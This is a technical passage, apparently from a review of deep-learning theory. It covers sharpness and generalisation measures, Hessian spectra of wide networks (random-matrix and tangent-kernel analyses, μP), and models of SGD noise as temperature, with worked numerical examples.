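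A bound five times the actual error does not explain why these networks do so well. The bound also applies to random weights drawn from Q, not to the single network that SGD found, and Dziugaite and Roy said that transferring it to that network may require additional structure. Later papers, including *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), have pursued bounds for the trained network itself. The 2017 calculation does show that the SGD solutions lay near large regions of weights that fit almost as well.

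### Measures that ignore rescaling

Another reply to the objection is to define sharpness so that rescaling does not change it. The simplest way is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size. If a and w both grow by 10 per cent, their product grows from 1 to 1.21 and the loss rises to 0.022, whether they start at (1, 1) or (0.1, 10).

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point and measures curvature in the space of these points, called the quotient. In the example, the quotient has one coordinate, the product p = aw, and the loss ½(p − 1)² has curvature 1. For squared loss and an exact fit, Miyagawa proves that the sum of the curvatures is at most 2B/η wherever SGD with batch size B and learning rate η is stable in a certain average sense. This limit loosens as the batch grows, in line with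 the findings of Keskar and colleagues. In a test on a network with 10 hidden units and 25 training examples, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate satisfied the limit.

From there, Miyagawa derives a generalisation bound, but it requires the training examples to cover the data distribution closely. The measure also depends on how distance is defined in the quotient space. Measuring p in units ten times larger raises the curvature from 1 to 100, so the choice of distance needs a justification.

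Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, measure sharpness by the trace, or sum of diagonal entries, of F⁻¹H. Here H is the Hessian of the loss, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small change in the weights changes the network's predicted probabilities. At a minimum, a change of coordinates transforms F and H in the same way, so the trace stays the same.

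The proof assumes that F has an inverse, but moving along a rescaling direction changes no prediction, so F is zero along it and has no inverse. Networks with rectified units, the subject of the original objection, therefore violate the assumption. Cross-entropy raises a second problem, because F computed on the training inputs then equals the Gauss–Newton part G. If the residual part S is negligible, F⁻¹H is the identity wherever F can be inverted, and its trace counts the curved directions without measuring how curved they are.

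In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues used only the diagonal entries of F and added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They reported that this version tracked test performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than the raw trace of the Hessian did. They acknowledged that it is only approximately invariant.

### Ranking thousands of networks

By 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of measures for predicting generalisation, but had tested most of them on only a few networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 of them. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay, optimiser, depth and width) and trained one network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.01, so that differences in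 training loss could not predict the generalisation gap. Repeat runs and a second data set, of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks.

They scored a measure by checking, for every pair of networks, whether it was higher for the one with the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. But a measure can get a good τ by tracking a single setting. One that captured depth perfectly and otherwise guessed would have a τ of 0.362. Their other score, Ψ, compares only networks that differ in one setting, then averages over the seven settings. That depth-tracking measure gets a Ψ of 0.11.

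| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound (based on each layer's largest stretching factor) | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| PAC-Bayes, random perturbations | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| PAC-Bayes, perturbations scaled to the weights | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Worst-case sharpness, perturbations scaled to the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |

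The sharpness measures depend on how much a network can be perturbed before its training error exceeds 10 per cent. The best of them, worst-case sharpness with scaled perturbations, ranked about 74 per cent of all pairs correctly. It did well on changes in depth (0.824) and learning rate (0.762), but poorly on width (0.269) and dropout (0.148). Scaling the perturbations improved both scores for worst-case sharpness but lowered Ψ for the PAC-Bayes measure, so these results only partly support the reply to the rescaling objection.

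Jiang and colleagues called their method a small step towards finding causes. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to averaging results across experiments. A measure that is always right in nine kinds of experiment and always wrong in the tenth averages 90 per cent accuracy, but it cannot be a correct general theory. The paper instead judged each of 24 measures by its worst case, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments that varied width, depth, learning rate and training-set size.

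No measure did better than a coin flip by this standard, and each one failed completely for some change of settings. The standard is strict because one bad case is enough to fail. In the separate tests, which were more informative, most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, and measures based on the size of the weights did best when the learning rate changed. All had trouble with width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures worked in a large fraction of those cases. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalisation measures are fragile.

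Dziugaite and colleagues also used the support vector machine to show how a measure can predict accuracy well without causing it. This linear classifier finds the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. The size of those weights gives a bound on the classifier's error, because training on easily separated data produces small weights. But doubling the weights after training changes no prediction, so their size cannot be what makes the classifier accurate.

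## 2017–2024: the Hessian spectrum of wide networks

While experimenters measured curvature and argued over whether it predicts test error, theorists tried to calculate the Hessian's spectrum from the network's structure. This is infeasible for a small network with particular weights, but it becomes possible when the layers are very wide, because a sum over thousands of random weights is nearly the same for every random draw.

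### Two random matrices

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, modeled each of the Hessian's two parts as a random matrix. The Gauss–Newton part G averages products of the network's gradients. If the entries of those gradients are independent and Gaussian, the eigenvalues of G follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which LeCun, Kanter and Solla also found for the curvatures of a linear neuron with finite data. The width of the distribution depends on φ, the number of weights divided by the number of examples.

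The residual part S has positive and negative eigenvalues, so they modelled it as a Wigner matrix, a random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalue distribution is a semicircle. Because S scales with the errors, the semicircle's width grows as the square root of the loss. They also assumed that the eigenvectors of S point in random directions relative to those of G, a property called free independence. Under these assumptions, the eigenvalue distribution of the full Hessian depends only on φ and the loss.

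At zero loss, the blend is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has no negative eigenvalues. As the loss rises, the semicircle widens and pushes the lower edge of the blend down until it crosses zero, at which point critical points turn from minima into saddles. If the average eigenvalue of G is 1 and the eigenvalues of S have a standard deviation of √(2L), the edge reaches zero at a loss of about 0.044 for φ = ¼, about 0.011 for φ = ½ and exactly 0 for φ = 1.

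Beyond the threshold, the share of negative eigenvalues grows as the excess loss to the power 3/2, so doubling the excess loss multiplies the share by about 2.8. The power is 3/2 because the density of eigenvalues rises as the square root of the distance from the edge, and integrating it over that distance gives 3/2. The 3/2 rule gave a formula for the trend that Dauphin and colleagues had seen in small networks, and Pennington and Bahri's simulations supported it.

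Pennington and Bahri (2017) also found a regularity they could not explain. When networks memorised data, the loss at the minima was close to ½(1 − φ)², where φ is the ratio of weights to data points. A linear model with the same number of weights, fitted to random labels of variance 1, has a loss of ½(1 − φ), so at φ = ½ the network's loss is half as large.

The weak point is the independence assumption. *Appearance of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning* (2021) points out that such results need strong simplifying assumptions, including that a network's inputs and weights are independent. The blend also has no outliers, and Huang and Deng note that the bulk of a trained network's spectrum has heavier tails than the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

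### One large eigenvalue and many tiny ones

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, derived properties of G by assuming random weights. They worked with the Fisher information matrix, which equals G for squared loss.

Let J be the matrix whose N rows are the gradients of the network's output on the N training examples. Then the P × P matrix G = JᵀJ/N has the same non-zero eigenvalues as JJᵀ/N, which is only N × N. If JJᵀv = λv with λ ≠ 0, then multiplying by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀv) = λ(Jᵀv), so Jᵀv is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue.

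The entries of JJᵀ are inner products between gradients. If the network is wide and the inputs are independent and random, every diagonal entry is close to one number a and every other entry is close to a smaller number b. A matrix with exactly these values has one eigenvalue of a + (N − 1)b, and its other N − 1 eigenvalues equal a − b.

For a linear network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units, 100 training examples and bias weights of variance 0.1, Karakida and colleagues' formulas give a = 3,300 and b = 300. After division by N, G has one eigenvalue of 330 and 99 others that average 30. The remaining eigenvalues, about two million, are zero, so the mean of all the eigenvalues is 0.0017. The large eigenvalue comes from the component that the gradients share, as in LeCun's neuron.

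In this scaling, the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to the width, while the average eigenvalue shrinks as one over the width. A wider network therefore needs a smaller learning rate, here below 2/330, or about 0.006. When Karakida and colleagues trained networks at many widths and learning rates, on artificial data and on MNIST, the loss diverged close to the limit they had predicted from random weights alone.

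### The tangent kernel and the two parts of the Hessian

The entries of JJᵀ are also the values of a function called the tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

It determines how training changes the network's outputs. Under gradient flow the weights move at a rate −∇L, so the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) ℓᵢ′

If the kernel K has a large value for two images, correcting the network's output on one also changes its output on the other. In 2018, Jacot and colleagues showed that as the width goes to infinity, the kernel no longer depends on the random starting weights and stays fixed during training. They drew weights with variance 1 and divided each layer's sums by the square root of the width. This scaling does not change which functions the network can compute, but it keeps the curvature from growing with width.

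Their 2019 theorem uses this to describe the Hessian throughout training. For every power k,

Tr(Hᵏ) ≈ Tr(Gᵏ) + Tr(Sᵏ)

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. The trace of H² is the sum of their squares, and so on for higher powers, which are called moments. The non-zero eigenvalues of G are those of the kernel matrix, with each example weighted by the curvature ℓ″ of its own loss and everything divided by N. For squared loss all the weights equal 1, so the spectrum of G stays fixed during training. For cross-entropy the weights shrink as the network becomes confident.

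A small example shows what happens to S. Take a linear network with one input, always equal to 1, and m hidden units:

f = (1/√m) Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ

Suppose the weights start with variance 1, the output is 0 and the target is 1. The only non-zero eigenvalue of G is the average of uᵢ² + vᵢ², which is about 2. S has m eigenvalues of +1/√m and m of −1/√m. At m = 1,000 these are ±0.032, so their squares add up to 2 but their fourth powers add up to only 0.002. In a wide network, S has very many tiny eigenvalues, so only its first two moments stay significant. These moments also shrink as training reduces the error. Cutting every error by a factor of 10 cuts the sum of squared eigenvalues by a factor of 100.

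The moments add because the product GS vanishes. G curves the loss only along combinations of the N gradients. Multiplying the second-derivative matrix of one output by the gradient of another gives the rate at which the first output's gradient changes as the weights move along the other gradient. In a very wide network that rate is close to zero, which is also why the kernel stays fixed. S therefore maps the directions in which G acts almost to zero. Every mixed term in the expansion of (G + S)ᵏ contains GS or SG, so only Gᵏ and Sᵏ remain.

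The eigenvalues of the Hessian are then those of G together with those of S, whereas Pennington and Bahri's assumption blends them. Pennington and Bahri hold the number of weights per example fixed, while Jacot and colleagues hold the number of examples fixed and let the width grow. In that limit, G does not shift the negative eigenvalues of S upwards, so they appear in H at any loss above zero. This agrees with Pennington and Bahri's model, in which the threshold falls to zero as φ reaches 1.

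Jacot and colleagues tested the theorem on networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, using 256 MNIST digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels and squared loss. The first four moments, averaged over 250 networks, matched the predictions. S affected only the first two moments, and only early in training. At width 1,000 they compared the 20 leading eigenvectors of each part and found that S was small in the directions where G was large, and vice versa. The proof requires smooth units and takes the layers to infinite width one after another, but the test networks had layers of equal width.

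### Counting flat directions

A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has 784,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 1,785,000 weights, excluding biases. With 256 examples, G has at most 256 non-zero eigenvalues. Once the network fits the examples and S is zero, at least 99.98 per cent of directions are flat.

Before that, S can curve many more directions. For this network, Jacot and colleagues' upper bound on its rank, the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, is 4 × 1,000 × 256 = 1,024,000, or 57 per cent of all directions. Most of those directions have tiny curvature, so they are nearly, but not exactly, flat.

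The count also depends on the amount of data. With all 60,000 MNIST digits and ten outputs, the limit on the rank of G rises to 600,000. The network has 1,794,000 weights, so only about two thirds of the directions are guaranteed to be flat at an exact fit. Symmetries such as rescaling create some flat directions regardless of the data.

Depth changes how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Jacot and colleagues describe two regimes for very deep networks, depending on the nonlinearity and the scale of the weights. In one, the kernel becomes nearly the same for all pairs of inputs. For example, a kernel matrix for 256 inputs with diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.9 has one eigenvalue of 230.5 and 255 of 0.1, so the loss has a narrow valley and training is slow. In the other, the kernel values for different inputs shrink. With off-diagonal entries of 0.1, the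 eigenvalues are 26.5 and 0.9, and the ratio between them falls from about 2,300 to 29. They plotted the loss around a minimum with and without normalised units, and normalisation made the valley much less narrow. They suggest that normalisation layers may speed up training for a similar reason.

### Why wide networks become linear

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explained why the kernel stays fixed. Their simplest case is a network with one input, m hidden units and fixed output weights vᵢ = ±1:

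f(w) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢx)

Its gradient has entries vᵢσ′(wᵢx)x/√m. Each one shrinks as the width grows, but there are m of them, and the squared length of the gradient is an average over the units:

‖∇f‖² = (1/m) Σᵢ σ′(wᵢx)²x²

For tanh units with x = 1 and weights of variance 1, this is about 0.46 at any large width.

Each weight feeds a separate hidden unit, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with entries vᵢσ″(wᵢx)x²/√m. Its largest eigenvalue is therefore its largest entry, not a sum of them. For tanh this is at most 0.77/√m, which is 0.077 for 100 units and 0.0077 for 10,000. Liu and colleagues proved the same scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones, with m as the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

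Liu and colleagues attributed the fixed kernel to small second derivatives, which keep the output close to linear over the distance the weights travel. Many researchers had attributed it to "lazy training", in which the weights hardly move, but Liu and colleagues objected that this depends on how one measures the movement. If the gradient has length at most 1, the weights must travel a distance of at least 1 to change the output by 1, however many weights there are. With 10,000 weights, each may move by only 0.01, but the total distance is still 1.

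They supported this with a counterexample in which a nonlinear function φ is applied to the output. The second derivatives then include a term φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ that does not shrink with width, so the kernel changes during training even if every weight moves exactly as before. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network can have the same effect.

At finite width the kernel drifts during training. In *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) used a technique from particle physics to estimate that the average drift over a fixed training time shrinks as 1/width, faster than the 1/√width that earlier bounds allowed. They proved this for linear networks and some others, and conjectured it in general. They tested it by computing the quantity that sets the initial rate of drift for networks 128 to 8,192 units wide, averaged over 1,000 random initializations. This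 quantity scaled as the width raised to a power between −0.98 and −1.03 for linear, ReLU and tanh units. These results assume a small enough learning rate. With a larger one, a wide network can move abruptly to a region of lower sharpness, which researchers call a catapult.

### Why this makes training easy

A fixed kernel also guarantees that gradient descent finds a global minimum. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, built the argument on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Let e be the list of errors on the N examples and let γ be the smallest eigenvalue of K/N. For squared loss,

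‖∇L‖² = eᵀKe/N² ≥ γ‖e‖²/N = 2γL

If γ is positive, the gradient can be zero only where the loss is zero, so the landscape has no saddles or poor minima. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so L(t) ≤ L(0)e^(−2γt). With γ = 0.1, the loss falls by a factor of at least a million in 70 units of time.

The kernel matrix has N rows and rank at most P, so γ can be positive only if there are at least as many weights as examples. For very wide networks, γ is positive at the random starting point unless the data are degenerate. It stays positive because small second derivatives keep the kernel from changing much before the network reaches a solution.

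The guarantee does not need convexity. The loss ½(uv − 1)² has a minimum at u = v = 1, but its Hessian has an eigenvalue of −0.02 at the nearby point u = v = 1.01. Liu and colleagues argue that the solutions of a network with more weights than examples generally form a curved surface, around which the loss cannot be convex. The guarantee does not need near-linearity either, because applying a well-behaved nonlinear function to the output keeps γ positive even though it makes the kernel change.

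Such a proof needs enormous widths. Suppose a one-hidden-layer tanh network is trained on 256 examples, with gradients of length at most 1 and errors that all start at 1. Suppose also that the smallest eigenvalue of its kernel matrix starts at 0.1 and may fall to 0.05. Gradient flow may then travel a distance of up to 72, and the theorem requires second derivatives below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ over that distance. The bound 0.77/√m reaches this value at about 300 billion hidden units. Networks with a few hundred units per layer fit far more than 256 examples, so the theorem shows that width can make training easy but doesn't explain why it is easy at ordinary widths.

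### When the kernel moves

In the infinite-width limit with a fixed kernel, the network's internal features do not change, so it cannot adapt them to the task. Dividing the output by √m and multiplying the learning rate by m lets the features change. Theorists call this μP (maximal update parametrisation) or mean-field scaling. Jacot and colleagues showed that, after accounting for the larger learning rate, this scaling leaves G unchanged at the start of training but multiplies S by √m.

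The linear network with m hidden units shows the effect. These are the curvatures for 1,000 units, a starting output of 0 and a correct answer of 1, multiplied by the factor in the learning rate:

| | Fixed-kernel scaling | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero eigenvalue of G at the start | 2 | 2 |
| Eigenvalues of S at the start | ±0.03 | ±1 |
| Sharpness at the start | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| Sharpness after fitting the example | 2.00 | 2.83 |

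The last row follows because gradient flow keeps k² − 4cf² constant, where k is the average of uᵢ² + vᵢ², and c is 1/m in the fixed-kernel scaling and 1 in μP. In μP, k rises from 2 to √8 as f rises from 0 to 1, at any large width. A larger target value would raise the curvature more.

In μP, the squared eigenvalues of S sum to 2,000 at the start of training, while those of G sum to 4. But each eigenvalue of S has a magnitude of only 1, so the sharpness comes mostly from G. Jacot and colleagues relied on such sums when they suggested that S dominates the Hessian when features change.

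Noci, Meterez and colleagues measured sharpness in this regime in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024). They wanted to explain why engineers who use μP can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, even though the large model learns faster and its loss follows a different curve. For this to work, some property of the landscape must stay the same as the model grows.

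Researchers trained two-layer convolutional networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data. Under μP, the sharpness curves for different widths nearly coincided and levelled off close to 2 divided by the learning rate. Under the fixed-kernel scaling, sharpness fell as width grew, and the best learning rate changed with it. The researchers then used a network of width 4,096 to approximate infinite width and measured how much narrower networks differed from it during training. Under μP, the difference in loss grew roughly as time to a power above 0.6 and the difference in the largest kernel eigenvalue grew as time squared, but the difference in sharpness didn't grow. Smaller Hessian eigenvalues agreed less well across widths.

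The same held across depth in residual networks when each residual branch was also divided by the square root of the depth, although deeper networks settled further below the limit of 2 divided by the learning rate. When each branch had two layers instead of one, the sharpness curves for different depths separated and the best learning rate shifted. Both also happened in vision transformers, which have several layers per branch. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness starts to fall late in training at a time that depends on width, which slightly shifts the best learning rate even under μP.

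Stable sharpness and a reusable learning rate occurred together in these experiments, both in image networks and in GPT-2 trained on text, but the experiments do not show that one causes the other. Noci and colleagues could not test larger models because computing Hessians takes too much compute. Their theory covers only a linear network with one hidden layer. They proved that its training equations under μP do not depend on width, so width enters only through the random starting weights. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) has since proved that the learning rate transfers for deep linear networks, by writing the training loss as a polynomial in the learning rate.

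### Equal curvature, different predictions

The fixed-kernel limit is useful for thinking about generalisation because every solution has the same curvature. If a network is linear in its weights and the loss is squared, the Hessian is the same everywhere. Suppose such a network has two weights, and its output has gradient (1, 0) on the only training example, whose target is 1, and gradient (0, 1) on a test example. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) both fit the training example, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 0 at each, but on the test example they predict 0 and 5 respectively. Gradient flow from the origin reaches (1, 0) because it is the nearest solution, not because it is flatter.

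The labels do not affect the curvature either. In this limit, a network trained on correct labels and one trained on random labels have the same Hessian when they reach zero loss, so flatness cannot explain why only the first can do well on new data. That depends on how well the kernel suits the task. Gradient flow reduces the error fastest along the kernel's leading eigenvectors, which correspond to the sharpest directions of the loss, so a network learns quickly when the labels vary mainly along those eigenvectors.

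Outside the infinite-width limit, curvature can differ between solutions, and wide-network theory explains less. Karakida and colleagues calculated the Fisher–Rao norm, wᵀGw for squared loss, which other researchers had proposed as a measure of a network's capacity to overfit. Rescaling leaves it unchanged. In the example of Dinh and colleagues, it equals (2aw)² = 4 at every exact fit, however large the sharpness. Karakida and colleagues proved that its average over random weights does not depend on width. This is consistent with very wide networks not overfitting more than narrower ones, but the average is weak evidence about the weights that training finds. When Baskerville compared a VGG-16 image network trained with SGD to one trained with Adam, the sharper solution had better validation accuracy.

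## 2017–2026: gradient noise as temperature

The theory of very wide networks mostly describes gradient flow, which has no noise. Practical training uses mini-batches, which make the gradient noisy, and Keskar and colleagues argued in 2016 that the noise of small batches drives the weights out of sharp valleys. From 2017, several groups tried to make this precise by assigning SGD a temperature. A Boltzmann distribution favours wide valleys, but SGD settles into that distribution only with idealised noise that real networks do not have.

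### From noisy steps to a Boltzmann distribution

Suppose that every weight's mini-batch gradient has an independent random error of variance σ². Take one weight in a valley with curvature λ. A step of SGD multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, as on any quadratic, and adds a random kick of variance η²σ². The variance v of the weight therefore changes at each step as

v ← (1 − ηλ)²v + η²σ²

and stops changing at

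v = ησ² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

If ηλ is much less than 2, this is about ησ²/(2λ). A Boltzmann distribution has variance T/λ along the same direction, so the two agree when

T = ησ²/2

With η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, the temperature T is 0.0005. The true variance is close to T/λ only for small steps. It is twice T/λ at ηλ = 1 and infinite at the stability limit, ηλ = 2.

The same temperature applies to a valley of any shape. Let p(w) be the probability density of one weight. The slope of the loss carries probability downhill at a rate −L′p, and the random kicks carry it from regions of high density to regions of low density at a rate −Tp′. At equilibrium the two flows cancel everywhere, so Tp′ = −L′p, and the solution is p ∝ exp(−L/T). The same argument holds for many weights if the kicks are equally strong in every direction and at every point.

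Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance of the gradient error by B, so the temperature is proportional to η/B. Goyal and colleagues' rule of raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size therefore keeps the temperature fixed. Momentum raises the temperature, and a momentum fraction of 0.9 has the effect of a tenfold higher learning rate. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei showed in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) that momentum widens the distribution without changing its shape.

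"Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference" (2017) uses SGD to sample approximately, with little computation, from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights that remains plausible after seeing the data. For N examples with average loss L, the posterior is proportional to exp(−NL), apart from the prior, so its temperature is 1/N. The paper's best constant learning rate makes the average temperature of SGD equal to 1/N. With 50,000 examples, batches of 128 and a per-example gradient variance of 1 for each weight, that learning rate is 2 × 128/50,000, or about 0.005.

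### Two wells of equal depth

Two valleys can have the same minimum loss and the same curvatures except in 100 directions, where the second valley's curvature is a quarter of the first's. At temperature T, a Boltzmann distribution is twice as wide in each of those directions in the second valley, so it puts 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as much probability there. The sharper valley would be equally probable only if its minimum loss were lower by T × 100 ln 2, or about 69T, which is 0.035 at a temperature of 0.0005.

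These odds assume that the weights have had long enough to visit both valleys many times. With isotropic noise, the waiting time to cross a barrier grows as exp(height/T), so a barrier of 0.01 at this temperature makes the wait e²⁰, or about 500 million, times longer. Tests from 2018 onwards found little sign that networks cross barriers in ordinary training. Training from a random starting point may still be more likely to reach a wide valley, but the Boltzmann formula does not give that probability.

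### Noise that follows the curvature

The gradient noise in a real network varies with direction. With squared loss and one output, the gradient of a single example is its error times ∇f. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, so the covariance of the gradients is the average of (error)² ∇f∇fᵀ. If the squared errors average s² and are unrelated to ∇f, this covariance is s²G, where G is the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. When G is close to the whole Hessian, the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most.

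Mandt and colleagues derived a general equation for the spread of the weights in a quadratic valley:

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) C

Here Σ is the covariance of the weights, H is the Hessian and C is the covariance of single-example gradients. If C = s²H, the solution is Σ = (ηs²/2B) × the identity matrix. The curvature cancels, so the weights spread equally far in every direction.

This distribution is not Boltzmann in the loss. On the quadratic with curvatures 100 and 1, the points (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a loss of ½, so a Boltzmann distribution would make them equally likely. When the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the first point is much more likely because it is closer to the minimum. In thermal equilibrium, each direction adds T/2 to the average loss, whatever its curvature. With this noise, the steep direction adds 100 times as much as the gentle one, so its effective temperature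 is 100 times higher.

The two valleys now have the same width, so the 2¹⁰⁰ advantage disappears. Flatness still matters, because the noise raises the average loss by (ηs²/4B) times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is larger in the sharper valley. Huang and Deng add that this noise makes escape from sharp minima easier, and argue that it selects flat solutions more effectively than isotropic noise would. They also describe a calculation by Mori and colleagues for squared loss, where the noise weakens as the loss falls. In that case, the escape rate depends on the logarithm of the loss barrier and changes as a power of the learning rate, not exponentially.

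Mandt and colleagues assumed Gaussian noise with constant covariance, small steps and a quadratic valley with positive curvature in every direction. On a linear regression for wine quality, the measured spread of the weights closely matched their equation. A deep network with hundreds of thousands of flat directions violates the assumption of positive curvature. Chaudhari and Soatto treated the general case in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017).

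Chaudhari and Soatto assumed that SGD settles into a stationary distribution and wrote it as exp(−Φ/T), which defines a new energy Φ. SGD then minimises a free energy in which Φ replaces the loss. They proved that Φ equals the loss if and only if the noise is isotropic. If the loss is quadratic and the noise covariance is proportional to its Hessian, Φ is proportional to the squared distance from the minimum. Leen and Moody had described such an effective potential in 1992, but they had no deep networks on which to measure the noise.

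Chaudhari and Soatto measured the covariance matrix of the gradient noise in small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its rank was only 0.3 to 2 per cent of its size, and its spectrum hardly changed between 20 per cent of the way through training and the end. In a network with a million weights, a rank of 1 per cent leaves 990,000 directions without noise. Almost all of these directions are flat, yet the volume argument relies on noise to spread the weights along flat directions.

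When the axes of the gradient noise are not aligned with those of the curvature, the weights may not reach equilibrium, in which moves between any two regions are equally frequent in both directions, even after the loss has levelled off. In Chaudhari and Soatto's theory, a leftover force instead drives the weights around closed loops. They assumed that this force neither concentrates nor disperses probability.

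To look for loops, they trained a small network on 7 × 7 pixel images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data and saved the weights after every pass. The weights' movements were stronger at low frequencies than at surrounding frequencies, and the weights stayed correlated over very long times. This rules out rapid, memoryless jitter around a minimum. It is weaker evidence for loops, since weights drifting slowly along nearly flat directions would also stay correlated for a long time.

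Researchers also disagree about the size of the kicks. Some have reported gradient noise with heavy tails, meaning that very large kicks are far more common than under a bell curve. Such kicks could throw the weights out of a valley in one jump, and the valley's width would then matter more than its depth. Huang and Deng describe this as actively debated. In language models, other researchers have attributed heavy-tailed gradients to the uneven frequency of words.

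### Local entropy

If SGD does not reliably favour volume, an algorithm can do so on purpose. In 2017, Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues proposed Entropy-SGD, which replaces the loss at each point with a free energy of its surroundings:

F(w) = −T ln ∫ exp(−[L(w′) + (γ/2)|w′ − w|²]/T) dw′

The integral adds up the Boltzmann weights of all points w′, and the γ term makes distant points count less. The integral's logarithm, which physicists call the local entropy, is large if many low-loss points lie near w.

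In a quadratic valley, the free energy at the bottom is the lowest loss plus (T/2) ln(λ + γ) for each direction of curvature λ, up to a constant. Without γ, this term would be minus infinity for a flat direction. With γ = 1, a direction with curvature 100 adds 1.96T more to the free energy than one with curvature 1, compared with 2.30T more without γ.

The gradient of F is γ(w − ⟨w′⟩), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average position of the surrounding points. Entropy-SGD estimates that average with a short run of Langevin dynamics started at w, then moves w towards it. The runs add computation to every update.

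The idea came partly from networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as +1 and −1, as in the harder version of Gardner's problem. Huang and Deng explain that such networks can have many isolated solutions, but the solutions noisy algorithms reach tend to lie in dense clusters. Baldassi and colleagues described these clusters by counting the low-loss solutions near a given one, rather than looking only at that solution's loss.

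Rescaling the weights still changes local entropy, because the γ term measures distance in the raw weights. This casts doubt on Huang and Deng's claim that local entropy resolves the ambiguity Dinh and colleagues found in measures of sharpness. For the output aw with target 1 and γ = 1, the free energy at a = 10, w = 0.1 is about 1.8T higher than at a = w = 1 when T is small, even though both settings compute the same function.

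### Measuring a temperature

In 2025, Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead measured the loss and the entropy, then looked for the temperature that would explain them. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 for 1.6 million steps at each of many fixed learning rates. The small network, with 8 channels, could not fit all the training images, but the large one, with 64 channels, could.

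Normalisation layers make a network's output independent of the length of its weight vector, but the length still changes the effect of each update. Sadrtdinov and colleagues therefore made every layer's output independent of the length of its weights and rescaled the weight vector to length 1 after every update.

Estimating the entropy exactly would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of weights. As a substitute, they took M = 1,000 weight vectors from the path of SGD, linked each to its 50 nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links. Up to a constant, the estimate is

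S = P ln(total length) − (P − 1) ln M

so the entropy is higher when the points are farther apart.

The free energy here is U − TS, where U is the average loss, T is the temperature and S is the entropy. At its minimum, a small change in the learning rate must change U and TS by the same amount, which gives T = dU/dS. For example, if a slightly higher learning rate raises U by 0.01 and S by 10,000, the temperature is one millionth.

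In the small network, the loss and entropy levelled off at values that rose with the learning rate, and the temperature also rose smoothly with it. Sadrtdinov and colleagues left out the lowest learning rates, at which the runs had not settled, and the highest, at which the weights wandered almost uniformly over the sphere. The large network behaved similarly at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01. Below that, its loss and entropy kept falling throughout training. For these runs, the researchers calculated dU/dS from the changes over time, and it fell steadily towards zero. The large network could approach a minimum because its noise died away.

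They illustrated the difference with a loss on an ordinary sphere, where each training example is fit exactly along one great circle. Two great circles always cross, so two examples have a common solution, and SGD converged to it exactly. Three great circles usually have no common point, and SGD kept jittering around the best compromise. The large network only approximated the first case, because its single-example gradients shrank more slowly than the full gradient, roughly in proportion to its 0.78th power. The exponent came closer to 1 when they trained on fewer images.

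These results fit free-energy minimisation but test it only weakly. The definition T = dU/dS guarantees that the free energy has a stationary point at the observed learning rate, so the only remaining check is whether loss rises by more with each extra unit of entropy. Noise that follows the curvature also produces this pattern. With such noise, U rises in proportion to η and S rises as (P/2) ln η, so dU/dS rises with η even though the distribution is not Boltzmann in the loss. The measured T is then the average of the temperatures along different directions.

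### Weight decay as pressure

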